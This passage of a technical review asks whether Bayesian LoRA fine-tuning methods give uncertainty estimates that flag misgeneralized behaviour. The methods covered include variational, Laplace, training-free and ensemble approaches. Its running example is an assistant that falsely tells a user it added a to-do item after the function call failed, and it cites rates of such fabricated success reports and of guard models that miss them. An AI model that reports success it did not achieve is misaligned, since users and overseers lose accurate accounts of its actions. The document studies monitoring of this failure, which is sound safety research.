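# Can uncertainty estimates from fine-tuning warn that trained-in behaviour will fail to generalize?

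## What it would take for uncertainty to flag a failure to generalize

Fine-tuning takes a large language model that has already learned from a vast body of general text and trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to make the model behave in particular ways, such as refusing harmful requests or reporting failed actions truthfully. The examples cover only some of the situations the model will meet. On inputs unlike them, called out-of-distribution (OOD), the trained-in behaviour may fail without any sign in the reply. Bayesian methods might provide a warning. Ordinary fine-tuning learns one set of weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. Bayesian methods learn a probability distribution over many sets, in the hope that these will produce different answers where the training data did not constrain them. Most experiments on this idea measure how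 well confidence matches accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Far fewer test whether the answers also differ when trained-in behaviour fails.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on transcripts in which it calls a function, reads the result and truthfully tells the user what happened. The call succeeds in every transcript. After release, a user asks the assistant to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list. The function returns an error, but the assistant replies that it has added the task, with a due date. Two rules fit the transcripts equally well, "report what the function returned" and "tell the user the task is done", and the assistant learned the second. This is an example of misgeneralization, which is behaviour that meets the training goal on inputs like the training data but departs from it on others, often with full competence and confidence.

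Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use the same to-do list example in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, but they train a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. The only function calls in its training data were successful ones, all labelled "safe". It classified the false report as safe too, so the same gap in the data can cause errors in both the assistant and the classifier that monitors it.

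*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses the term "false success" for an unsupported claim that an unavailable action or task succeeded. On AppWorld, a suite of personal-app tasks, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that such claims make up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly announce completion. In the 1,024 test items of *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), there were no dishonest answers when the tool returned an error status, but the rate reached 45.3% when the status read "ok" and the value came back redacted, truncated or otherwise unusable. These rates show how often honest reporting fails, but not that unfamiliar inputs caused it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that people can recover from an honest "the data is unavailable" but not from a fabrication they have not noticed. A reliable uncertainty score would turn these unnoticed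 fabrications into honest reports of failure.

### The safety case for Bayesian methods

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that robust training and monitoring benefit from, and "may even require, models that maintain uncertainty". Uncertainty could identify the inputs on which new training examples would help most, and it could determine when a monitor that uses few resources should pass a case to one that uses more. An uncertainty score that rose on the first failed function call would serve both purposes, even if no one had yet thought to write a test for failed calls. The paper leaves open whether the uncertainty should be Bayesian or come from a model's reasoning in words.

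*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, gives a fuller argument. Several explanations usually fit the same data. Ordinary training rewards fit, so a model that relies on a single good explanation scores as well as one that spreads probability across all of them. If two explanations fit equally and only one predicts that an action is harmful, a model that relies on a single explanation may use the other one and assign the action no risk. Averaging over both gives a risk nearer one half.

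Bayes' rule supplies the weights for that average. Each explanation is weighted by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior (its probability before the data arrive) times its likelihood (the probability of the data under that explanation). In the tool example, both rules predict every transcript equally well, so their likelihoods are equal and their posterior odds stay at the prior odds, however many successful calls the developer adds. With even prior odds, the averaged prediction at the first failed call puts probability 0.5 on a false report, the greatest uncertainty possible with two outcomes. With prior odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "tell the user the task is done", it puts 0.99 on a false report, which leaves little uncertainty to detect. Uncertainty can therefore warn of the failure only if the prior gives both rules substantial probability.

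Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, develop a more cautious version. Averaging over theories can understate the risk predicted by the true one, so they instead select the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Suppose one theory has posterior 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.01, while another has posterior 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.8. The average risk is about 0.09. The cautious rule selects the second theory, whose product is 0.08 against 0.009, and uses its risk estimate of 0.8. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data from one source, the selected theory's risk estimate is at least as high as the true theory's. The proof requires the true theory to have nonzero prior weight. It also assumes that no two theories predict the same observations, but the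 two rules in the tool example do.

Neither proposal is about the weights of a fine-tuned language model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explicitly prefers a distribution over causal theories to one over neural networks. Some Bayesian researchers have also become less enthusiastic about distributions over neural networks. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argued for Bayesian deep learning in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. Two years later, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* that the usefulness of Bayesian approaches for language-model inference remains unclear. They cited an argument that distributions over weights can represent uncertainty poorly in models with far more weights than the data determine. They would leave the language model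 as it is and apply Bayesian reasoning in the software that decides which model or tool to call. The safety argument therefore gives good reason to consider several explanations, but much less reason to expect that sampling weights will produce them.

### From one set of weights to many

A large model has billions of weights, too many to compute a full distribution over, so most Bayesian fine-tuning works on a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. Training leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Adapters of this size can carry trained-in behaviour. One method in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) takes a few minutes to train an adapter on a model's attention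 layers so that the model gives the same answer as under neutral conditions even when the prompt pushes it towards a false one.

Ordinary fine-tuning ends with one adapter, and often with too much confidence. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that language models are often reasonably calibrated after their general training, and that fine-tuning on a specific task tends to make them overconfident, especially when the dataset is small. Bayesian fine-tuning treats the adapter's weights, θ, as the unknown "theory". The prior p(θ) describes which weights are plausible before fine-tuning, and the posterior after seeing data D is

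p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × p(D | θ).

To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights from the posterior, runs the model with each, and averages the output probabilities. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so variational, Laplace and ensemble methods approximate it in different ways, and the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends on the approximation.

The average alone hides something important. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, set out the standard way to recover it, using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Its unit is the nat. It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when both are equally likely. Three quantities follow:

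- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the entropies of the individual models. It remains even when the weights are fixed.
- Epistemic uncertainty is total minus aleatoric. It comes from not knowing the right weights, and it is zero exactly when all the models give the same probabilities.

Suppose five sampled models receive the same harmful request. Three refuse with probability 0.95 and two with probability 0.05. The average is 0.59, which has an entropy of 0.68 nats. Each model's own prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.20 nats, so epistemic uncertainty, the difference between the two, is about 0.48 nats. Two of the models have learned a different rule from the other three, and a few more training examples of the right kind would settle which rule is correct. If five other models all refuse with probability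 0.59, the average and its entropy are the same, but each model's entropy is also 0.68 nats. Epistemic uncertainty is then zero, because the models all agree that the odds of refusal are close to even.

For a language model, the uncertainty estimate depends heavily on which outcomes the calculation covers. "The call failed" and "I couldn't add that" are different strings, but they make the same honest report. A model may therefore spread its probability over many next words even when its behaviour is settled. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues point out that the reverse also happens, with probability concentrated on a few words while there is real uncertainty about what matters for the task. The refusal example assumes that someone has already grouped the possible replies into "refuses" and "complies".

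### When a score is a usable warning

The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says that epistemic uncertainty should be low inside the training set and high outside it. The common measures for testing this give good scores for different things.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Confident mistakes raise NLL sharply, because −ln p is 0.11 when p is 0.9 but 4.6 when p is 0.01. Lower values are better for both ECE and NLL.

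AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. An AUROC of 1 means the scores separate failures from successes perfectly, and 0.5 means they rank them no better than chance.

Two imaginary models show how far these can diverge. Each handles 900 of 1,000 requests correctly. Model A is always 90% confident. Model B is 99.9% confident on the 900 it gets right and 99% confident on the 100 it gets wrong.

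| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| NLL | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A has better ECE and NLL than model B, but its scores can't identify failures because it gives every failure the same score as every success. Model B looks badly overconfident, yet a threshold between 99% and 99.9% would separate all of its failures from its successes. Temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's output scores by one number fitted on held-out data, could reduce B's overconfidence, but it couldn't make A's scores rank failures below successes. A good calibration result on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that a method will identify which replies fail to show the trained-in behaviour.

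Some real systems behave much like Model A. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each question from chat models trained on human feedback. On 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all ten answers meant the same thing. On those questions, uncertainty scores based on repeated sampling did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500. The entropy of the individual words did slightly better, at 0.603. Liu sampled answers from a single set of weights, so the result does not rule out that several sets of weights would disagree.

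In deployment, a monitor must also raise few false alarms, because people can review only so many. Feng and colleagues set their threshold so that it flags 1% of safe conversations drawn from the same source as the training data (in-distribution, or ID, conversations). They report recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor catches. Recall at this threshold is a harder test than AUROC. If the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a recall of only about 30% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

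Much of the literature, including *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), computes AUROC for how well a score separates out-of-distribution from in-distribution inputs, regardless of whether the model got them right. A high AUROC of this kind shows that the score detects novelty, but not whether it detects errors.

### Unfamiliar, unsure and wrong

That ambiguity covers three separate questions: whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the model is unsure, and whether the behaviour will be wrong. The hope for Bayesian fine-tuning depends on the model's uncertainty predicting wrong behaviour, but people often defend it with evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

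A model can be confident about unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs that is shown an airplane. If the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier will label it with confidence, because nothing in its training required it to represent what makes an airplane different from both. They found the same problem in a text model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which scored 96.3% on its own test data. A threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution examples as familiar also accepted more than nine in ten examples from two other collections of sentence pairs. A model can also be unsure about familiar inputs. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show objects from several classes.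 Classifiers are unsure which label to give these photographs, and their uncertainty barely separates them from out-of-distribution images, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

Li and colleagues think epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem. With unlimited ID data, the posterior shrinks to a single set of weights and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though OOD inputs still exist. They show this in a small image classifier, whose OOD detection worsened toward that of a single model as its training data grew. The argument is strong when the data can determine the weights. It is weaker for the failed function call, because successful transcripts never distinguish the two rules. An exact posterior would therefore still assign probability to both, though an approximate one might not.

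Unfamiliar inputs need not produce wrong behaviour either. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was absent from their guard model's safety training. The guard model alone flagged none of them. When they added a novelty detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's internal representation lies from those of the training data, the combined system flagged 98.4%. Adding twenty Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced that to 7.6%, so false alarms of this kind are easy to fix once someone has noticed them. Conversely, the guard model missed about 9% of unsafe conversations of the kind it was trained on, and a novelty detector should not be expected to catch those.

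The two cases that matter most are a model that is unsure but right and one that is sure but wrong. The divided group of five above still refuses the harmful request on average, so an alarm there would waste a reviewer's time. For the second case, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues open their paper with two chat assistants that misidentified the chemical formula of sulfuric acid, one stating 100% confidence and the other 90%. This is an error of fact, and the assistants wrote out the confidence figures themselves, but a model that misgeneralizes confidently is also sure and wrong. CSET's *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, a primer from a Georgetown University research centre, explains that no mathematical guarantee ensures that a system will perform as well after deployment as it did in the lab.

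In the to-do list case, suppose the developer trains five adapters instead of one, all from the same pretrained model and on the same successful calls. If all five learn to report success whatever the function returns, they will agree when the first error occurs, and epistemic uncertainty will be zero just as the behaviour fails. A warning requires at least one adapter to have learned to report what the function actually returns, and the sampling method must give that adapter enough weight for the disagreement to be noticeable.

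## How variational, Laplace and ensemble fine-tuning estimate uncertainty

A monitor for the to-do list assistant could run several versions of the assistant's adapter on the failed call and check whether they disagree. The methods differ mainly in how they produce those versions. Variational fine-tuning learns how much random noise to add to each weight while it trains the weights. The Laplace method trains one adapter normally, then calculates how far its weights could move without making it fit the training data much worse. An ensemble repeats the training from several random starts. Apart from ensembles, nearly every method here produces its versions by shifting the weights of a single trained adapter, so the versions can disagree about the failed call only if those shifts change the reply.

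To compare the methods, suppose a simplified adapter has a success weight, which affects the reply to every successful function call, and an error weight, which affects the reply only when a function returns an error. Real weights don't divide this neatly. The training transcripts contain no errors, so they don't constrain the error weight. A useful method would have to vary the error weight a lot, to expose this gap in the data, and the success weight very little, to avoid false alarms.

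### Variational fine-tuning

Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions and train until one member of it, q, lies as close as possible to the true posterior. The usual family is mean-field, which means that each weight has its own bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation, independent of all the others. Training minimizes

−E_q[log p(D | θ)] + β × KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ)].

The first term measures data fit as the penalty on the training answers, averaged over weights drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from the prior, which is the average of log q(θ) − log p(θ) over the same draws. It is zero when q equals the prior and grows as the two move apart. The factor β scales this second term. At β = 1, the whole expression equals the KL divergence between q and the true posterior plus a constant, so minimizing one minimizes the other.

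The two terms pull the noise in opposite directions. Suppose the training loss around a weight's mean is a parabola with curvature h, so that moving the weight by δ adds ½hδ² to the loss. Noise with variance v then adds ½hv on average, and the data-fit term favours less of it. The KL term favours a variance equal to the prior's, s². At β = 1 the two balance at

v = 1 / (h + 1/s²).

With a prior variance of 1, if the success weight has a curvature of 99, its variance is 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.1. The error weight has a curvature of zero, so it keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1. A monitor needs this behaviour, which depends on training reaching the balance point.

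Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, applied this scheme to LoRA. BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) gives every entry of the matrix A a mean and a standard deviation and treats B as ordinary weights. The prior for each entry of A is a bell curve around zero, which amounts to a prior over the full weight matrix centred on the pretrained model. A training step works like this:

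1. For each entry of A, draw a random number from a standard bell curve, multiply it by that entry's standard deviation and add the mean.
2. Run a small batch of training examples through the model with this noisy A and measure the error.
3. Adjust the means, the standard deviations and B to reduce the error. Ordinary gradient descent can do this because each noisy weight is a smooth function of its mean and standard deviation once the random number is fixed (the "reparameterization trick").
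4. Adjust the means and standard deviations to reduce the KL term as well.

Wang and colleagues draw only one noisy A per step. They then flip the signs of the noise at random for each example, a technique called flipout, so that the examples in a batch don't all share the same noise.

The noise starts close to zero and has only a few thousand steps to grow. Wang and colleagues tested the KL term alone, starting from a standard deviation of 0.01 with a prior standard deviation of 1. With the usual formula for keeping standard deviations positive, the noise took nearly 100,000 steps to converge. Writing the standard deviation as the square of a trainable number cut this to about 5,000, the length of their main fine-tuning runs. They also doubled the weight on the KL term with each batch, so that the model fits the data first and the noise settles later. These choices matter most for the error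 weight. The training data don't affect the size of its noise, so the final width depends on the prior and on how long the KL term was applied.

The method adds noise only to A because of how LoRA starts. A begins with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model begins as the pretrained one. As long as B is exactly zero, noise in A doesn't change this. If B is noisy too, the product still averages zero, but a single draw can move the model far from the pretrained one, and training uses one draw per step. When Wang and colleagues put equal noise on both matrices, the loss became undefined on every dataset. Dividing B's noise by 100 made training stable, but it doubled the extra memory and gave slightly worse calibration on most datasets.

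Fixing B also limits how the samples can differ. Noise in A reaches the layer's output only through B, whose columns span at most 8 of the 4,096 dimensions in a rank-8 adapter of the size described earlier. Those directions come from training on successful calls, so when the first error arrives, BLoB's samples can only combine them in different ways.

To score a new input, BLoB draws ten versions of A and averages their predictions. The same ten predictions give the epistemic uncertainty.

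### Fewer random numbers, or different ones

BLoB increases the number of trainable values by about half, which amounts to millions in a model with 7 billion weights. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, reduced this to about a thousand. Their method, ScalaBL, inserts a short list of r numbers, s, between the two matrices, where r is the adapter's rank:

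W = W₀ + B diag(s) A.

Each number in s scales one of the adapter's r components and has a learned mean and standard deviation. A and B have no noise. BLoB learns 32,768 standard deviations in a 4,096-wide layer at rank 8, while ScalaBL learns eight. The objective is the same as before. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of these methods, runs both with one draw per training step and ten at test time.

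The saving changes which inputs can make samples disagree. ScalaBL's noise multiplies the adapter's response, so a component that does not respond to an input adds no noise. Suppose one row of A is (1, −1) and the input to the layer is (2, 2). The response is 2 − 2 = 0, and it stays 0 when multiplied by the noise. In BLoB, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on both entries, the response to the same input has a variance of 0.01 × (4 + 4) = 0.08. So if the adapter does not respond to an unfamiliar input, BLoB's samples can still disagree on it, but ScalaBL's will agree.

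*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes rank-wise variational dropout, which also has one noise setting per component but applies it to the entries of both A and B. Each entry's variance is its squared mean times a ratio α, shared by all entries in the component. The KL term pushes α up, while the data-fit term keeps it low for components that help fit the data. Doyle and colleagues drop a component once log α reaches 4, when its noise variance is about 55 times the squared mean, so training also determines the adapter's rank. At test time they average the predictions from 4 to 16 draws.

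In ordinary LoRA, the components have no meaning of their own, because one can mix the rows of A and undo the mixing in B without changing the product. Tying noise to components gives them a meaning, but it has drawbacks for a monitor. If the error weight and the success weight belong to the same component, the training data keep the noise ratio low for both. A weight whose mean is zero gets no noise at all.

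*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) places a random mask between B and A and keeps it active during prediction, so its uncertainty estimates also concern whole components. *BaLoRA* (2026) makes the noise on A proportional to the size of each weight and adds a small network that adjusts the noise for each input. The network can increase the noise on unfamiliar inputs, but it learns from the same fine-tuning data as the adapter and may generalize just as badly.

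Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, changed the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Their method, IVON-LoRA, replaces the standard optimizer AdamW with one called IVON. At each step IVON measures the gradient at slightly perturbed weights. If nudging a weight upwards also raises its gradient, the loss curves upwards there, and IVON keeps a running estimate h of this curvature to set the size of its steps. The variance then comes at almost no extra cost:

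v = 1 / (λ(h + δ)).

Here h is the curvature of the average loss per example, δ is the weight decay (a constant pull towards zero that acts as the prior) and λ acts as the number of training examples. The method adds noise to both A and B, so the samples can include directions outside the span of B's means.

The size of the disagreement also depends partly on λ, which a developer can change. Quadrupling λ halves every standard deviation, including that of the error weight, and lowering it at test time makes the samples more diverse. An alarm threshold would therefore hold only for the λ at which it was tuned.

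After training, Cong and colleagues set to zero, in each matrix, the 10% of weights with the largest variance, so they no longer vary between samples. They found that this improves calibration without hurting accuracy, which makes sense for weights that hardly affect familiar inputs. But the error weight would be among the first set to zero, which would remove the disagreement a monitor relies on.

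All of these methods except the random mask use bell curves, and most treat the random numbers as independent. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. For each layer, it learns a distribution over two small matrices, 9 × 9 in the main experiments, and projects one up to the size of A and the other up to the size of B. The same 81 numbers determine the main pattern in each large matrix, so its entries are correlated across draws. A normalizing flow, an invertible function with trainable parameters, reshapes the bell curve over the small matrix into a more flexible distribution. The method also adds further noise with its own learned scale. If the distribution over the small matrices shrinks to a point and the extra noise vanishes, the method becomes ordinary LoRA. In principle, correlated noise is better suited to changing a whole rule of behaviour, because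 such a rule probably depends on many weights at once and independent noise on those weights would tend to cancel out.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace method starts from an adapter that has already finished training. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, call their version Laplace-LoRA. Ordinary training with weight decay finds the weights with the highest posterior probability, θ̂. Close to that peak, a parabola approximates the logarithm of the posterior, and a parabola on the log scale is a bell curve on the ordinary scale. The method uses this bell curve as the posterior, centred on θ̂ with covariance

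Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹.

F measures the curvature of the data fit, I is the identity matrix and λ is now the prior precision (one divided by the prior variance). For a single weight, this is the formula from the variational section, so the two approaches agree when the loss is a parabola. When it isn't, they can differ substantially, because Laplace uses the curvature at one point, while variational training samples the loss across the distribution of noisy weights.

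Yang and colleagues use the Fisher information for F. For each training example, they take the gradient of the log-probability of every possible answer, multiply it by itself, and weight the result by the model's probability for that answer. They then sum over all answers and examples. With two possible answers, an example contributes p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the difference between their scores, where p is the model's probability for one of the answers. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 if the model is 90% sure and only about 0.001 if it is 99.9% sure. An adapter that is extremely confident on its training data can therefore have low measured curvature and wide noise, even on the weights that produced those answers.

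The full matrix F is far too large to store. A rank-8 adapter for Llama 2 7B, the model in these experiments, has about 6 million weights, so F would have about 36 trillion entries. The Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC) makes it manageable in a few steps:

- It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of F. Yang and colleagues treat A and B as two separate layers. The block for an 8 × 4,096 matrix A still has about 1.07 billion entries.
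- Within a block, each example's contribution combines two things: the products of the layer's inputs with one another and the products of the gradients at its outputs. KFAC averages the two separately over the data, as if they were unrelated, and then multiplies the averages. That leaves one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and one 8 × 8 matrix.
- The larger of these has as many entries as the pretrained weight matrix, which would cancel LoRA's memory savings. Yang and colleagues therefore store only a low-rank version of it and build that version up piece by piece, without ever forming the full matrix.

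Unlike a mean-field posterior, the approximation keeps some of the correlation between weights in the same layer, but it ignores correlation between weights in different layers.

One could now draw weights from the bell curve and run the model with each draw. Earlier work had found that this often does worse than a linearized model, so Yang and colleagues replace the network with a straight-line approximation around θ̂:

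f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂).

Here f(x; θ) is the list of scores, or logits, for the possible answers, and J(x) contains the gradient of each score with respect to the weights. Because the approximation is linear, a bell curve over weights gives a bell curve over scores, with covariance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ. The method draws sets of scores from the bell curve over scores, converts each set into probabilities and averages the probabilities across draws.

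Suppose the fitted adapter scores "the task is done" 4 points above reporting a failure, which gives it a probability of 98%, on both a successful and a failed call. On the successful call, changing the success weight by one unit changes this gap by 3 points. If the weight has a variance of 0.01, the gap has a variance of 3² × 0.01 = 0.09, and the averaged probability stays at 98%. On the failed call, the gap is equally sensitive to the error weight, but that weight has a variance of 1, so the gap has a variance of 9. The averaged probability drops to about 87%, and reporting a failure scores higher in about 9% of the draws of the weights. The assistant would still make the false claim, but a monitor would detect much more disagreement between draws than on the successful call.

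That result depends on the prior precision λ, because the error weight's variance is 1/λ. Yang and colleagues choose λ by maximizing an estimate of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training answers averaged over all the weights the prior allows. This requires no separate validation data, which helps when examples are scarce. But all the weights share one λ, so the weights that the data do constrain determine the error weight's variance.

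Researchers disagree about whether to add the noise after training. Wang and colleagues argue that doing so gives a worse approximation, because the noise is centred on the weights that ordinary training produced, even if they are overfitted. In BLoB, the noise also affects the means, since training has to keep the loss low across all the noisy versions. Yang and colleagues consider the separation an advantage because developers can keep their existing training process and apply Laplace to the resulting adapter. Cong and colleagues object that the method needs another pass through the training data, which may no longer be available. They also point out that the gradients become unmanageably large when the answer can be any word. With 6 million adapter weights and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, J(x) would have 192 billion entries for each token. This is a serious obstacle for an assistant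 that writes free text, but much less so for a safety classifier with two outputs. Applying the approximation only to the adapter on the model's output layer needs less computation.

### Training-free Bayesianization

In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add noise to a trained adapter without calculating any curvature. Their method, TFB, uses a single noise level σ for the whole model. They search for the largest σ that does little harm to performance on a reference set.

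To make a given σ add the same amount of noise everywhere, TFB first rewrites B as r perpendicular directions with strengths d₁ to d_r, and adjusts A so that the product BA doesn't change. It then gives every entry in row i of A a standard deviation of σ/dᵢ. B multiplies the noise in that row by dᵢ, so the noise in BA has a standard deviation of σ along each of the r directions.

TFB finds σ by binary search. It tries the midpoint of a range and measures how much the noisy adapter's performance differs from the original's. If the change is within the tolerance, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. By default, Shi and colleagues use the training data as the reference set and allow NLL to change by 0.3%. They also tested accuracy as the measure, with a tolerance of 1%. In their timing experiments, the search used 500 examples and at most five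 rounds, narrowing the range up to 32-fold. The reference examples don't need labels, because the original adapter's answers can be used instead.

Shi and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a form of variational inference. They assume that the loss is convex in σ over the search range and that the prior is centred on the trained weights and wider than that range. Under these assumptions, for every weight on the KL term, some tolerance gives the same σ. The developer has to choose a tolerance instead of a prior width, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best tolerance varies between adapters. An overfitted adapter, for example, can usually take a larger one.

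TFB's simplicity is a weakness for detecting misgeneralization. In the simplified adapter, TFB raises the noise on the success weight and the error weight together until replies to successful calls start to get worse, so the success weight sets the limit for both. Laplace gave the error weight ten times the standard deviation of the success weight, while TFB gives them the same one. TFB's search does not identify which weights the training data did not constrain, though its samples may still disagree more on failed calls if the model's replies there happen to be more sensitive to noise.

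### Ensembles and cheaper relatives

To estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, a developer trains several adapters on the same data with different random seeds and compares their answers. This requires no formula for the variance. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use three adapters as a baseline. The seed changes the initial values of A, the order of the training examples and any random dropout. The adapters share the pretrained weights and the objective, and they start from the same behaviour because B starts at zero in all of them.

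Independent training can take the adapters to different solutions, even ones far apart in weight space. One could learn "report what the function returned" and another "tell the user the task is done". But the procedure doesn't encourage the adapters to differ. Successful calls produce no direct gradient on the error weight, so gradient descent tends to leave it where it started. If the pretrained model already favours one of the rules, all the adapters may well favour it too.

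The uncertainty estimate also depends on how the adapters' answers are combined. Wang and colleagues average the adapters' scores before converting them into probabilities. Suppose one adapter gives the false report a probability of 99.99% and two others give it 30%. Averaging the probabilities gives 53%, a clear sign of trouble. Averaging the scores gives 92%, because the score behind 99.99% is extreme enough to outweigh the other two. An ensemble meant to give warnings should therefore average probabilities, or at least keep the individual answers.

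Several methods are designed to get some of this diversity from one training run. A checkpoint ensemble compares copies of the adapter saved at different times. Yang and colleagues use the three most recent, saved 1,000 steps apart. Doyle and colleagues describe SWAG-LoRA, which fits a normal distribution to the weights that the adapter passes through during training and draws new adapters from it. The spread of these adapters depends on how much the weights move late in training, which depends on the learning rate and the randomness of the batches. A weight with no gradient hardly moves, so it gets little variance even though the data don't constrain it.

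Monte Carlo dropout is simpler still. Dropout switches off a random share of the adapter's inputs during training, usually to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at test time and compares the outputs of several passes. Yang et al. and Wang et al. both use a dropout rate of 10% and ten passes. Researchers set this rate in advance, so it doesn't reflect how much training data there was or which weights the data constrained.

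### From samples to a score for a written reply

In multiple-choice experiments, researchers read the model's scores for the answer letters, rescale them into probabilities that add up to one, and compare these across samples. Wang and colleagues say that written answers need further investigation. The assistant's message about the to-do list has no answer letters, so a monitor would have to let each version of the adapter write a reply and count how many replies claim success.

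Cong and colleagues do something similar for maths word problems. They draw several models from the posterior, sample solutions from each and pick the final number by majority vote. A close vote could also serve as a warning. But solutions from a single model vary too, so to isolate epistemic uncertainty, the monitor would have to sample several from each model and check whether the answers vary more between models than within each one.

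This makes the resources needed per query important. Even on multiple-choice questions, Lin and colleagues found that using four samples took 2.8 to 6.3 times as long as a single ordinary answer, depending on the method. The table lists the resources each method requires by design, with the number of samples its developers or testers typically use.

| Method | What is random | When the variance is learned | Training cost | Cost per query | What sets the size of the variance |
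|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB | Every entry of A | During training | One run, with about half again as many trainable values | 10 passes | Data fit against the KL term, prior width, length of training |
| ScalaBL | r scaling numbers per layer | During training | One run, with 2r extra values per layer | 10 passes | Data fit against the KL term, one setting per component |
| IVON-LoRA | Every entry of A and B | During training, by the optimizer | One run, with almost no overhead | 10 passes | Curvature, weight decay and λ |
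| Rank-wise variational dropout | Entries of A and B, with one noise ratio per component | During training | One run, with r extra values per layer | 4–16 passes | Size of each weight times a learned ratio |
| Bayesian-LoRA | Two small matrices per layer, plus extra noise on A and B | During training | One somewhat longer run | 2–4 passes | Data fit against the KL term, shape of the flow |
| Laplace-LoRA | All adapter weights, through a linearized model | After training | One run and another pass through the training data | One pass, plus gradients for every possible answer | Curvature at the trained weights and a shared prior precision |
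| TFB | Every entry of A, with one noise level for the model | After training | One run and a short search without gradients | 10 passes | Tolerance on the reference set |
| LoRA ensemble | The whole adapter, through the training seed | No separate step | One run per adapter | One pass per adapter | How far independent runs diverge |
| SWAG-LoRA | Adapter weights | From the path of training | One run, with running statistics of the weights | One pass per sample | Movement of the weights late in training |
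| Monte Carlo dropout | Which of the adapter's inputs are switched off | Never: chosen in advance | One run | 10 passes | Dropout rate |

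## Theory of what the weight variance measures and how it collapses

A Bayesian adapter can flag the failed function call only if its error weight varies from one sample to the next. Working out the best variance for a single weight shows that the prior determines how much that weight varies.

### The variance of a single weight

Take one weight near the end of variational training. Let h now stand for the curvature of the loss on an average example. With N examples, noise of variance v adds ½Nhv to the data-fit term. The prior is a bell curve with variance s², and the part of the KL divergence that depends on v is ½(v/s² − ln v). The factor β scales that part, so the best v minimizes

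½Nhv + ½β(v/s² − ln v).

The slope of this expression is zero when Nh + β/s² = β/v, which gives

v = β / (Nh + β/s²).

At β = 1, this is the balance point from the account of variational fine-tuning, with Nh as the total curvature. It also matches the variance formula in Cong and colleagues' IVON-LoRA method if λ = N/β and δ = β/(Ns²).

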